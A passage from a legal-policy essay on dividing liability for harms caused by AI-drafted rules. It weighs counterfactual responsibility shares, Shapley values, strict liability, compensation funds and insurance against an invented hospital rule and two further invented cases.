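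| Choice of test, by the committee | A better test | 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.081 | 36% |

The three values add up to 0.225, although Rule 27 raised the risk by only 0.09. The formula counts much of the harm three times because a better decision at any of the three points could have prevented it. Dividing each value by 0.225 gives shares that add up to 100%.

*HANSARD* (2026), which proposes a way to investigate failures in systems of several AI agents, describes the opposite problem. If a harm has two sufficient causes, removing only one does not prevent it. If another vendor's rule would have hidden the same warning, each vendor could say that the patient would have been injured anyway, and each would have a *κ* of zero.

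*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to responsibility. This method solves both problems. A party's Shapley value is the average amount by which correcting its decision lowers the risk, taken over every order in which the parties could correct their decisions one at a time. If the review and the test catch faults independently, the shares for Rule 27 are 43% for drafting, 21% for approval and 36% for the test, and the underlying values add up to exactly 0.09. The two vendors whose rules both hid the warning would get half each.

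Both methods depend on who counts as a separate party. The same committee approved Rule 27 and chose the test, so the hospital group bears 60% under Hu and colleagues' formula if the two decisions are counted separately. A court could instead treat them as one decision. A diligent review and a better test together would have stopped the rule 96% of the time, so the committee's *κ* would be 0.0864 and its share would fall to 49%. On a $500,000 award, the hospital group would pay about $55,000 less for the same conduct.

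### What to compare a careless approval with

The table compares the committee's hurried approval with a diligent review. If a court instead compared it with no review at all, the committee's *κ* for approval would be zero, because Rule 27 would still have taken effect and the risk would still have been 10%. That comparison would let careless reviewers escape responsibility, since the less a committee does, the less difference its absence makes.

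Hu and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want a comparison that preserves the party's role, which suggests imagining a committee that did its job. But they also describe the comparison as one that "removes or neutralizes" the party's decisions, and they don't specify how well the imagined committee should perform. If a proper review would catch 90% of such faults instead of 60%, the share for approval rises from 24% to 32%. Choosing between those figures first requires a moral judgement about how much care a hospital owes its patients, much as a negligence court has to decide what reasonable care required.

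The formula can still make that judgement visible. A hospital that wrote down 60% would have to defend that figure, and could test it by planting faulty drafts among the real ones. Hu and colleagues give a similar answer to people who doubt that parties with different values could agree on shares. They argue that a framework should show where the value choices are so that people can contest them.

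The size of the residue is less clear. If the parties' shares add up to 100%, as they do here, nothing is left for institutions, and the formula does not determine when a court should leave them something. There is also little evidence for the method. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues used logs to predict which AI agents would fail at tasks such as web browsing, but did not measure how much a vendor or an approver had contributed to an injury.

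### A fund or compulsory insurance

In its 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for cases that insurance did not cover. Buiten and colleagues note that legislators sometimes combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, so that the victim gets paid even if the liable party has no money.

New Zealand goes further. Since 1974, a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and injured people generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme covers injuries caused by medical treatment, including those caused by failures in supporting systems, so a patient harmed by Rule 27 would have a good chance of being paid. The US has a narrower scheme for vaccine injuries, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents.

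A fund saves the patient from having to prove who dropped the time limit. But if everyone pays the same into it, careful hospitals gain little from their care. Suppose 1,000 hospitals share the fund's costs equally. A precaution that costs one hospital $16,000 and prevents $80,000 of harm would reduce its own contribution by only $80.

Insurers can restore some of the incentive by charging careful customers less, if they can tell which customers are careful, and a provenance record would help with that. But insurers may be reluctant to sell the cover, because a single model might write rules for hundreds of hospitals. One fault could then produce thousands of claims at once, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed millions of computers in a day. Since January 2026, standard US policy wording for general liability cover has included an optional exclusion for generative AI.

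Someone can also receive a payment without learning what happened. In New Zealand, a separate commissioner investigates complaints about health care. Without a similar commissioner, a hospital group could pay its premiums and never account for Rule 27.

### The proposals in three cases

Rule 27 caused a physical injury that careful people could have prevented. Two further invented cases test the proposals in other conditions.

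In the first case, a maintenance layer drafts a welfare agency rule that refuses housing benefit to any applicant whose address does not match their tax record. A woman who has just moved is refused, and she loses $4,800 before the agency corrects its mistake.

In the second, a hospital adopts an AI-written rule that cancels a routine blood test for young patients, after years in which the test found nothing. A new virus then damages a patient's blood before doctors know the virus exists. Everyone involved was careful, but the cancelled test would have revealed the damage early.

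| Proposal | Rule 27 | Benefit wrongly refused | Harm nobody could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named approver | Explains the rule but cannot pay | Explains the rule and may be able to withdraw it | Explains the rule but deserves no blame |
| Strict liability for deployer | Hospital group pays | Agency pays | Hospital pays despite its care |
| Strict liability for vendor or developer | Vendor or developer pays; committee has less reason to check | Probably nothing if the law covers only injury and property | Vendor or developer pays, unless the law excuses undiscoverable risks |
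| Shares by control and knowledge | Vendor 40%, hospital group 60%, on the invented figures | Agency and vendor share the loss, after a costly inquiry | No party has a share |
| Fund or insurance | Pays without proof of fault | Nothing if the scheme covers only injuries | Pays without proof of fault |

For Rule 27, the patient would do best under a liability rule that lets them sue one solvent defendant without arguing about shares. The hospital group and the vendor could then divide the cost between themselves. They would have good reason to settle, since two defensible calculations differ by only about $55,000 and a trial with expert witnesses could easily cost more.

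The size of the loss matters even more in the benefit case, where a claim of $4,800 is far too small to justify calculating *κ*. The agency should pay the benefit it owed regardless of who devised the rule, just as Australia had to refund the Robodebt payments. A named official with the power to withdraw the rule could be more valuable here than in the hospital, because the agency has probably used the same rule to refuse other people who moved recently, and most of them may never appeal.

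The virus case is the hardest to resolve with shares based on knowledge. Cancelling the test contributed to the injury, so the hospital and the vendor each have a positive *κ*. But neither could have foreseen the harm, so neither would pay anything under Hu and colleagues' formula. The remaining responsibility should go to institutions that failed to prevent or absorb the harm. If no regulator could have foreseen the virus either, the only possible failure is that nobody had set up a way to compensate such patients.

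Strict liability would compensate the patient, but it might discourage hospitals from adopting rules that do more good than harm. A fund would spread the cost more widely. Nobody could have taken precautions against a virus that nobody knew about, so the usual worry that a fund makes people careless hardly applies here.
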